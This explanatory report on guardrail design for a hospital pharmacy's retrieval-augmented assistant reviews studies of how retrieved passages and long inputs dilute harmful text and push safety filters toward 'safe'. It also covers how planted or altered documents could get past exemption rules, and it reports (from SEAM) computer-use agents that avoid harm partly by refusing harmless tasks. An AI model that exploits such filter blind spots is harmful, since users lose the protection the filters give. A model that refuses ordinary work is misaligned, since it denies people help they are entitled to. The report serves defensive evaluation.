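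*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that turning on search lowered accuracy on SafetyBench, a test of knowledge about safety, from 88.5% to 80.6% through an API, but only from 85.9% to 84.4% in the chat interface. These scores don't measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Still, the difference between the interfaces suggests that a pharmacy should test its assistant through the same one its users will have.

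A low rate of harm can also mean that a model isn't doing much. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, in tasks where the danger was apparent only from information on the screen. Proprietary models caused harm far less often than open ones, but three of the five did so partly by not acting. Those three completed only 24–66% of the harmless versions of the tasks, compared with 92–100% for the other models. The pharmacy would need to count how many of the nurse's ordinary questions its assistant answers, as well as how many dangerous ones it declines.

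## Does retrieved text make the filter judge worse?

Retrieved passages may also affect the safety filter, which in many systems processes them along with the question. If they change its classifications, the pharmacy could lose some of its protection even though the filter itself is unchanged.

She and colleagues measured this in a study first posted in October 2025. They gave filters the same question or answer twice, once with retrieved documents and once without, and counted how often the verdict changed:

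flip rate = cases in which the verdict changes / all cases

Nobody needs to know the right verdict to calculate a flip rate, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy. Some flips correct an error and others create one. If w is the share of flips that create an error, then among N cases

extra errors = N × flip rate × (2w − 1)

When w is 0.5, the good and bad flips cancel out, so the documents change some of the filter's verdicts but not its overall accuracy. Above 0.5, the documents make the filter less accurate.

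### Five filters, with and without Wikipedia

The researchers tested Meta's Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. OpenAI didn't build these two as filters, so the researchers gave them the same instructions as Llama Guard. All five models used the same list of 16 kinds of harm.

The test used 6,795 harmful questions from seven public collections. A word-matching search found five Wikipedia passages for each question. To test input filters, the researchers submitted each question alone and then the full RAG prompt, with the passages before the question. To test output filters, they had eight models answer the RAG prompts, which produced 54,179 answers. Each filter judged every answer twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and its passages.

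Input filters changed their verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and output filters in 8.4%. Every question was harmful, so any input flip from "unsafe" to "safe" was an error, and 72% of input flips went that way. The answers had no reference labels, so the researchers judged 150 output flips by hand, 30 for each filter, and found that 64% were for the worse. The figure ranged from 10 of 30 for Llama Guard 3, where the documents corrected more errors than they caused, to 24 of 30 for Llama Guard 4. These per-filter figures are rough because the samples are small.

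A filter could be stable when judging questions but unstable when judging answers, or the reverse. The gpt-oss-20B model was the second most stable of the five on questions but the least stable on answers, where about 15% of its verdicts flipped. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on questions but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on answers. Stability also depended on which model wrote the answers. Answers from Gemma-7B caused the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most in gpt-oss-20B. A pharmacy that replaces its answering model should therefore test its output filter again.

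### What the averages hide

Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on questions, with 24% of its verdicts changing when the passages were added. About 90% of those flips were for the worse. Out of 1,000 harmful questions, about 216 would change from a correct "unsafe" to a wrong "safe", and about 24 would change the other way, so the filter would miss about 192 more harmful questions than it does without the passages.

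She and colleagues report that, on average across all five filters, the share of harmful questions missed rose by 7.3%, apparently in percentage points, which is 73 extra misses per 1,000 questions. Repeating the earlier calculation with the five-filter averages, a flip rate of 10.9% with 72% of flips for the worse, gives only about 48.

The calculation fails because the filters that flip most often can also have the largest share of flips for the worse. Suppose one filter flips on 24% of questions, with 90% of its flips for the worse, and another flips on 4%, with half for the worse. The first misses 192 more questions per 1,000 and the second misses no more than before, so the average increase is 96. Calculating the increase from their average flip rate (14%) and average share of bad flips (70%) gives only 56. The pharmacy will run just one filter, so it needs that filter's own flip rate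 and share of bad flips.

### How many documents, and which ones?

Most of the flips occurred with just one document. gpt-oss-20B flipped its verdict on 12.4% of answers with one document and 15.5% with eight. The other output filters flipped only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points more often as documents were added. Retrieving two passages instead of five would therefore do little to help the pharmacy. Some of the first document's effect may also come from the wording of the RAG prompt, since the baseline was the bare question.

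For every output filter except gpt-oss-120B, the flip rate was 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points lower with random documents than with relevant ones. Three input filters also flipped less often with random documents, but Llama Guard 4 flipped even more often.

Replacing word-matching search with Contriever, which compares embeddings, lowered flip rates for all five input filters and four of the five output filters. Many flips remained, so the problem isn't limited to one kind of search.

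### The lean towards "safe"

She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions from two collections designed to expose excessive caution. Adding documents changed the input filters' verdicts on about 14% of them, but this time only 33% of the changes were for the worse. In most of the others, a filter that had wrongly blocked the question now allowed it, and the false-positive rate fell overall.

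The documents pushed the filters' verdicts towards "safe" for both harmless and harmful questions. This single shift makes the filters more accurate on harmless questions like the nurse's and less accurate on dangerous ones. The effect is similar to raising the filter's threshold, except that the operator didn't choose to raise it.

The researchers suggest two explanations. The filters may associate neutral, informative prose with safe content, or they may default to "safe" when a complicated input makes them uncertain. A third possibility is that longer inputs make harmful content harder to detect. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 filters on short labelled texts, some harmful and some not, placed inside harmless Wikipedia prose. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of harmful texts that the filters caught fell by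 an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of harmless texts that they passed rose by an average of 1.3 points.

| Filter | Harmful texts caught, 256 words | At 1,024 words | At 32,768 words | Harmless texts passed, 256 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 25.1% | 7.3% | 92.6% | 98.6% |
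| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 0% | 95.8% | 100% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |

The 1,024-word column is the most relevant to an ordinary RAG prompt, since five passages of around 200 words come to about that length. WildGuard's decline on harmless texts is partly a formatting problem. On the longest inputs, the software couldn't read about 40% of its replies, and the researchers counted those as errors.

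To find out whether length itself was to blame, Chen, Wu and Hu also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text. The share caught then fell by about 18 points instead of 51. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, which they measured as the harmful text's share s of the whole input:

s = words in the harmful text / all words

They traced the effect inside six of the filters. A language model uses a set of weights, called attention, to determine how much each earlier token influences the next step. As the filler grew, the attention on the harmful text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. The gap between the model's scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank, until "safe" often scored higher.

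Dilution could also help explain why a single document causes most of the harm to the filter's judgments in She and colleagues' test. Their passages had at least 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. A 15-word question makes up all of the text when it stands alone, about 8% with one passage, and under 2% with five, so its share falls by far the most when the first passage is added. The question's position at the end of the prompt may have limited the harm from further passages, because Chen, Wu and Hu found that filters were better at catching harmful text at the beginning or end of an input than in the middle.

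The two studies reached different results on relevance. In Chen, Wu and Hu's test, filler on the same subject as the harmful text lowered the filter's detection rate by 2 to 4 percentage points less than random filler did. They think related text keeps the filter sensitive to the subject. They had removed every passage that any of their screening filters flagged as unsafe, and they counted only whether the filter caught the harmful text, whereas She and colleagues counted changes in the filter's judgment in both directions. Neither effect is large enough for the pharmacy to account for in its design.

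It is also unclear whether the overdose leaflet would push a filter towards "safe". The leaflet is neutral and informative, like Wikipedia, but it is full of the words that self-harm filters detect, and the emergency-department notes mentioned earlier triggered a filter.

### Telling the filter to think harder, or to ignore the documents

She and colleagues tried two general remedies. One was to raise the gpt-oss models' reasoning effort, which was set to low in the main experiment. On the high setting, gpt-oss-120B flipped about 0.5 percentage points less often on questions and 1.5 points less often on answers. A smaller share of its flips on questions were for the worse, but it still missed more harmful questions with documents than without them. gpt-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. The extra reasoning would also add a delay to every question on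 the ward.

The other remedy was a new prompt with a notice that the user's message might contain retrieved documents and an instruction to ignore them and classify only the request or answer. Flip rates fell slightly for three of the five input filters and all five output filters. But for four of the five input filters, a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse.

A lower flip rate can therefore hide a less accurate filter. Suppose a filter flips on 100 of 1,000 questions, and 70 of those flips introduce errors while the other 30 correct them, for a net increase of 40 errors. A new prompt reduces the flips to 90, but 72 of them introduce errors, so the net increase rises to 54.

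### Should the filter read the documents?

The simplest way to avoid the disturbance is to give the input filter only the question. Without the passages, Llama Guard 4 doesn't miss those additional 192 questions. Chen, Wu and Hu provide some support for this approach. When they let six filters attend only to the harmful part of a long input, the share caught rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. They could do this only because they had planted the harmful text and knew where it was. A RAG system can similarly isolate the question, because its own software assembles the prompt and can track where the question starts and ends.

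An input rail in NeMo Guardrails can check the user's question without the retrieved passages, and so can a Bedrock guard tag placed only on the question. The passages then need a separate check. An Azure filter that reads the whole prompt is more exposed to errors caused by retrieved text. She et al. tested five filters, but none was a hosted filter from these companies, so how much retrieved text affects their filters is unknown.

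Hiding the documents from the filter can also remove information relevant to its verdict. She et al. assume that a general-purpose filter should give the same verdict on a question whatever documents accompany it. This is reasonable for a question that is harmful by itself, but less so for "Please summarise this report", where any harm is in the report. An output filter that reads only the question and answer can't tell whether a dose came from the committee's leaflet or from the model's training. Some changes of verdict would be correct in a real system, because a document can reveal something important about the request.

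Checking each passage separately covers part of this gap. Chen, Wu and Hu tested a version for long texts that cuts the input into pieces, runs the filter on each, and flags the whole input if any piece is unsafe. With 256-word pieces, average F1 across six filters rose from 0.40 to 0.78 on the longest inputs. Cutting made the results slightly worse on the shortest inputs. Retrieved text already comes in passages, so the pharmacy could check them without any cutting, and could do so at ingestion instead of while the nurse waits.

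The gain would probably be smaller on a ward. About 58% of the test inputs were harmful, so false positives had limited influence on the score, whereas nearly all the pharmacy's questions are legitimate. Checking pieces separately also misses harm that arises only when they are combined, as when the parent's question about a toddler is paired with the adult dose.

Another option is to run the input filter both with and without the documents and block the question if either verdict is "unsafe". At Llama Guard 4's rates, this would avoid the 216 wrong releases and keep the 24 useful corrections. It would also block every harmless question flagged in either run and take twice the computing. This approach might suit the public website better than the wards.

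The filter can be given context without being given whole documents. A line stating that a passage comes from an approved leaflet, and that the reader has logged in as ward staff, adds a dozen words instead of a thousand. It should dilute the question much less, though neither study tested this. The pharmacy should also limit how much conversation history it gives the filter. When Chen, Wu and Hu used real chats as filler instead of Wikipedia, the share of harmful texts caught fell from 68.7% at 256 words to 44.0% at about 2,000. The filter may miss the visitor's message about seeing no way forward if it is also given an hour of unrelated conversation.

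### Filters trained for longer inputs

These results don't show that retrieval makes every filter worse. She et al. added raw documents to filters that hadn't been trained to handle them, whereas Meta trained Class-RAG to use retrieved examples, each with a label that bears on the verdict. An encyclopaedia passage has no such label, and the filter has to distinguish it from the text it should be judging.

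Training seems to affect how well a filter handles long inputs. The steadiest filter in Chen, Wu and Hu's test was gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI fine-tuned to classify text under a written policy. It lost 15 points between the shortest and longest inputs, while Llama Guard 3 lost 52. The two differ in size and design as well as training, so the reason for the gap is uncertain.

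*AprielGuard* (2025) describes a filter that the software company ServiceNow trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, including records of agents calling tools. In ServiceNow's test on 4,326 simulated agent workflows, the filter caught 77% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3 caught 23% and wrongly flagged 5%. ServiceNow's filter caught fewer unsafe workflows, 67%, when it wrote out its reasoning first. ServiceNow built both the filter and the test, so the test probably favours its own product. A record of tool calls also differs from a question with retrieved documents attached.

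In a conversation, ServiceNow's filter looks for harmful content only in the assistant's reply and checks the user's message only for attempts to manipulate the system. The pharmacy visitor's message would therefore probably not trigger the filter, no matter how well it handles long inputs.

The pharmacy can measure the effect on its own filter with fairly little work. It could run the filter on 1,000 past questions, with and without the leaflets that the search returns, and have a pharmacist read only the cases in which the verdict changed, which would be about 109 at the average rate for input filters. The sample has to include plenty of messages like the visitor's. If it contains only ordinary questions from the wards, most of the changes may well be for the better, and the leaflets will appear to improve the filter even though it is missing more of the dangerous messages.

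## Where source rules and content rules fail, and how to combine them

If retrieved text can make the filter less reliable, the pharmacy has another reason to use fixed rules for which text may pass. These rules can exempt text by source or by content, but the two kinds fail in different cases.

Suppose the source rule exempts every passage labelled as the committee's and any answer the model writes only from those passages. The content rule exempts any wording that matches text on the approved list, whatever its source. The ordinary filter checks everything else and flags the overdose paragraph and anything very similar.

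| Case | Source rule | Content rule |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes the dose in a leaflet after approval | Wrongly passes, because the label stays the same | Correctly withholds the exemption, but would also wrongly block a leaflet after a harmless correction |
| Somebody uses a committee member's account to add a harmful document | Wrongly passes, because the account supplies the label | Correctly withholds the exemption, unless the account can also edit the approved list |
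| An unapproved website prints the overdose paragraph word for word | Wrongly blocks, because the website isn't an approved source | Correctly passes |
| A nurse pastes the paragraph into her question | Wrongly blocks, because the text comes from a user | Correctly passes the pasted words and leaves the rest of her message to the filter |
| The model summarises the leaflet faithfully | Correctly passes, but would also pass an unfaithful summary | Wrongly blocks, because the new wording matches nothing |
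| The answer quotes part of a sentence and reverses its meaning | Wrongly passes, because the source is genuine | Wrongly passes, unless the rule requires whole paragraphs |
| The search returns a superseded leaflet | Wrongly passes, because the committee did issue it | Wrongly passes until somebody takes the old text off the list |
| The answer combines two approved paragraphs that mislead together | Wrongly passes, because both come from the committee | Wrongly passes, because both match |

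The last case could arise with two products that contain the same painkiller. Each leaflet correctly gives the maximum dose of its own product, but a reader who sees both paragraphs together may think it is safe to take both doses.

The pharmacy could require a text to satisfy both rules. The content rule would catch the altered leaflet and the misused account, but the misleading quotation, the superseded leaflet and the combined paragraphs would still pass both rules. Requiring both would also block everything that either rule blocks, including the nurse's pasted paragraph and the faithful summary. Fixing the remaining errors takes further conditions, some of which are familiar from computer security.

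### Lists of approved programs

Many organisations let their computers run only programs on an approved list, a practice called application allowlisting or, in older documents, whitelisting. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) compares several ways for a computer to recognise an approved program. The main options closely resemble the pharmacy's.

A rule by location allows every program in a chosen folder. It needs little upkeep, because new programs and updates in that folder run without a new entry. On its own it is very weak, because a malicious program in the folder will also run. Strict limits on who can write to the folder make it stronger. The rule also covers every subfolder unless the administrator excludes one, according to Microsoft's *Select the types of rules to create*. If the pharmacy exempted a "committee" folder in its store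 and a colleague created a "drafts" folder inside it, the exemption would also cover text that nobody had approved.

A publisher rule allows programs that carry a particular company's digital signature. The list needs changing only when the organisation adds a publisher or a publisher changes its signing key. However, the rule may allow products the organisation doesn't want and old versions with known security holes, much as the committee's signature stays valid on a superseded leaflet.

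A hash rule allows one exact file, regardless of its name or location, so someone has to add an entry for every update and remove the old one. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that software may stop working if an entry is missing, and that a vulnerable version may still run if its old entry stays on the list.

Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker* ranks publisher rules as easier to maintain than hash rules and more secure than location rules. *Understanding AppLocker rule condition types* recommends publisher rules for signed files. Sedgewick and colleagues find that combining signatures and hashes is generally the most accurate approach, but can be a significant burden. When a publisher updates a program, the organisation checks the new version's signature and then adds the new version's hash to the list. The pharmacy could handle a revised leaflet in the same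 way, provided the software also removes the hashes of the old paragraphs.

The guide suggests that an organisation can build its first list by scanning a computer, but only a clean one, because the scan would otherwise approve any malware already there. For the same reason, the pharmacy shouldn't create its list by hashing everything in the store. The guide also suggests signing each program twice, as some organisations do. The software vendor's signature shows that the program is authentic, and the organisation's shows that it has approved the program. This would suit the manufacturer's brochure, which may be authentic even though the hospital hasn't vouched for it.

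Most allowlisting products also let an administrator name trusted updaters, which are programs whose changes go onto the list automatically. This saves a lot of work, but anyone who takes over an updater can get anything approved. The pharmacy's ingestion software would be a trusted updater if it could add hashes without a reviewer approving them.

All this takes staff. Sedgewick and colleagues advise organisations to expect to need dedicated people to run the system, and Microsoft recommends a change-management process for the rules and frequent checks that they work. A small pharmacy could probably manage a few hundred paragraphs that seldom change, but probably not a document collection that grows every day.

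### Where the comparison breaks

An allowlisted program runs as the organisation approved it, whereas a language model usually rewrites an approved passage before anyone reads it. Sedgewick and colleagues note that most allowlisting products check files in storage but don't ensure that they stay unchanged in memory. Such a change to software is an attack, but a RAG system normally works by changing the text it retrieves, so checking the stored leaflet is little help in judging the answer.

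A partly similar problem occurs when Microsoft's .NET software translates a program into faster code, which allowlisting can wrongly flag, according to Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues*. The block is usually harmless because the computer falls back to the original program. Similarly, if the filter blocks the model's paraphrase, the pharmacy's system could display the approved paragraph instead, as long as that paragraph itself qualifies for an exemption.

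The two kinds of list also differ in what happens to unlisted items. Allowlisting stops an unlisted program, so Sedgewick and colleagues urge caution with industrial control systems, which have to keep running. In the pharmacy, an unlisted passage goes to the filter, which may well let it through. Leaving out a good passage therefore does less harm than leaving out a necessary program, and the pharmacy can keep its list short and strict.

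### A combined rule

A stricter rule would exempt a flagged paragraph only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The user's question, together with the recent conversation, passed the input filter.
2. The paragraph comes from a store in which the committee's signature is valid.
3. Its hash matches a version that a named reviewer approved.
4. The whole paragraph appears word for word in the answer.
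5. The approval covers the category of harm that the filter flagged, and that category isn't on a list that no approval can override.
6. The approval covers this group of readers, hasn't expired, and nobody has withdrawn it.

If every condition holds, the system ignores that one flag for that one paragraph. Otherwise, the filter's decision stands. The system logs each exemption with the paragraph's hash, the reviewer, the category, the user's role and the filter's version, so that an investigator can see why the text was allowed through.

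A retrieval filter runs before the answer exists, so it can't check the answer's wording. It has to let the approved paragraph through to the model provisionally, and the system then applies the full rule when the answer is ready. The exemption should cover only that paragraph. If a filter gives one verdict for a whole text, the system could remove the approved paragraph and screen the rest, but a sentence telling the reader to ignore "the limit below" might look harmless on its own. It is safer for software to display the paragraph with a fixed introduction and no text from the model.

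Under this rule, the altered leaflet fails the hash test. The document planted through a committee member's account also fails it, as long as that account can't also record a reviewer's approval. The misleading fragment fails because it isn't a whole paragraph. The website's copy and the nurse's pasted copy still don't qualify, but the system can look up the matching paragraph in the signed store and show her that one.

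A superseded leaflet loses its exemption once its approval expires or somebody withdraws it. Expiry alone is weak protection. If approvals last a year and new guidance lowers the dose after a month, the old dose could remain exempt for eleven months unless the committee acts.

Two approved paragraphs can meet every condition and still mislead when they appear together. The pharmacy could limit exemptions to one paragraph per answer, or have reviewers record which paragraphs may appear together. Answering the parent who asks about a toddler still requires the separate check on whether the answer suits the question, and failing that check must override the exemption.

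### Categories that no approval can override

Some kinds of content have so little legitimate use that an exemption would gain almost nothing. In July 2026, Anthropic divided the cybersecurity work its safeguards blocked into two groups on roughly this basis. Security professionals could apply for access to dual-use work, such as developing tools to test a system's defences, but not to work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware.

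The pharmacy's list would certainly include sexual content involving minors, and it should include hidden instructions, which the committee's clinical review doesn't cover.

Self-harm is harder to place because Microsoft's filter has a single category for it, which could cover both the signs of an overdose in a leaflet and a text encouraging someone to take one. If the pharmacy put the whole category on the list, the nurse would lose the paragraph, but if it didn't, only the reviewer's judgement would keep a harmful text from getting an exemption. The pharmacy could allow reviewers to approve safety information about overdoses but never encouragement or a method. The software can't enforce that distinction if the filter reports only "self-harm", so two people should approve each paragraph in the category.

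A user's stated intent can matter as much as the subject of the request. By late 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program prohibited any request with stated malicious intent, even from its most trusted users. An equivalent rule for the pharmacy would allow no exemption once a user has expressed an intention to harm themselves.

### What an exemption gains and costs

The next two tables use only invented numbers to show how the pharmacy could compare these rules. Suppose the filter flags 1,000 answers connected with the committee's leaflets in one month, and pharmacists later judge 980 of them harmless and 20 harmful.

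| What the flagged answer contains | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A whole, current paragraph from the signed store | 600 | 4 |
| Approved wording from a website or a user | 60 | 1 |
| A paraphrase of an approved leaflet | 240 | 6 |
| A fragment of an approved paragraph | 50 | 3 |
| A paragraph from a superseded leaflet | 20 | 2 |
| Altered or planted text under the committee's name | 10 | 4 |

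The four harmful answers in the top row might be adult doses given to parents asking about children. If all 604 answers in that row meet every condition of the combined rule, and the simple content rule accepts fragments and superseded text, the rules have these results.

| Rule | Wrong blocks avoided | Harmful answers let through | Blocks avoided per harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source rule | 920 | 19 | 48 |
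| Content rule | 730 | 10 | 73 |
| Source and content rules together | 670 | 9 | 74 |
| Combined rule with all six conditions | 600 | 4 | 150 |

Which rule is best depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a wrong block. If one harmful answer is as bad as w wrong blocks, then

net benefit = blocks avoided − w × harmful answers let through

With w at 10, the source rule scores 730 and the combined rule 560. With w at 50, the source rule scores −30, which is worse than no exemption, and the combined rule scores 400. Above 150, the combined rule is also worse than no exemption. A ward where a nurse can check a doubtful dose with a colleague might justify a low w, but a public website would need a much higher one.

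The pharmacy could replace the invented numbers with real ones from a trial run. Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend testing an allowlist in a monitoring mode first, in which the computer runs unlisted programs and logs them. The pharmacy should instead keep the filter's blocks in force and log the answers that each rule would have released. A pharmacist could then read those answers, which no user would have seen.

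A month may be too short to measure rare harm. If the pharmacist read 600 answers and found none harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or three harmful answers a month.

A better filter would also change the result. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier for its Claude Fable 5 model and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's own testing, this cut the number of biology questions diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but does not report how often the classifier missed them.

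Suppose the pharmacy's filter improved as much, making 85% fewer wrong blocks while still flagging every harmful answer. The combined rule would avoid only 90 wrong blocks and still let four harmful answers through. With w at 50, its score would fall from 400 to −110. An exemption that was worthwhile with a crude filter can do more harm than good after an update, so the pharmacy should repeat the calculation whenever the filter changes.

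### Permission by user

The pharmacy could also base permission on the reader, for example by giving ward staff their own guardrail without the self-harm topic. This would help the nurse with summaries and pasted text, which the combined rule handles only indirectly.

AI companies expanded this kind of permission considerably in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a February pilot that gave security professionals more freedom based on identity and trust. OpenAI's reason resembles the problem of the nurse and the visitor, because the wording of a request to find vulnerabilities in code doesn't by itself show whether the person plans to repair the code or break in.

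By late 2026, Anthropic's programme had three tiers. Individuals could apply only for the lowest, which covered defensive work such as analysing malware. The middle tier, for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission, allowed up to 75 approved users, and the highest allowed up to 25. Anthropic changed only its cybersecurity safeguards for members, so approval didn't relax the rules on biology. It also retained members' data by default to monitor for misuse, and it could narrow or withdraw access at any time.

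Life scientists have similar routes. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their proposed uses. Anthropic has a separate verification programme for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company offers one model under two names. It reserves the version called Mythos 5.1 for trusted-access members, with safeguards that support their work.

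These programmes can also affect what the model itself refuses, which an exemption from an external filter can't. As of June 2026, the most specialised level of OpenAI's cyber programme used a model built for authorised security work, but OpenAI warned that approval doesn't remove all safeguards or refusals.

OpenAI prohibits approved organisations from passing their access on to customers and tells them to keep their approved workspace separate from anything that serves the public. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service. It accepts applications from firms whose own staff use the model and review the results before customers see them, but it does not yet accept applications for products that customers can prompt themselves. By the same logic, a pharmacist could use the relaxed assistant to prepare a reply to a patient, but the website would need a separate assistant without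 the relaxed filter.

Setting filter permissions by user can fail when ward staff share computers, because a login doesn't show who is at the keyboard. It also doesn't protect against a planted document, since a relaxed filter may let the false text through to the people who will act on it.

A user's profession doesn't establish their purpose either. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that the company had cut off researchers who hid their location and the aim of their work. Anthropic couldn't tell whether they meant harm, partly because each request in a dangerous biology project can look legitimate alone. Tom's Guide doesn't describe the researchers as members of a trusted-access programme, so the case isn't evidence that vetting fails. But it suggests that the pharmacy should review each user's exemptions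 together, because someone reading the log one entry at a time could miss a similar pattern.

Neither company, in describing its cyber programme, says how many wrong blocks it prevents or how much misuse it lets through, so the pharmacy can't use these programmes to estimate what its own rule would achieve. It can adopt their limits, such as a named list of users, a restricted category and revocable approval. The user's role belongs in the last condition of the combined rule, where it restricts who may receive an approved paragraph. If the role alone were enough, any text in the store could pass the self-harm filter on the wards, including the manufacturer's unchecked brochure.
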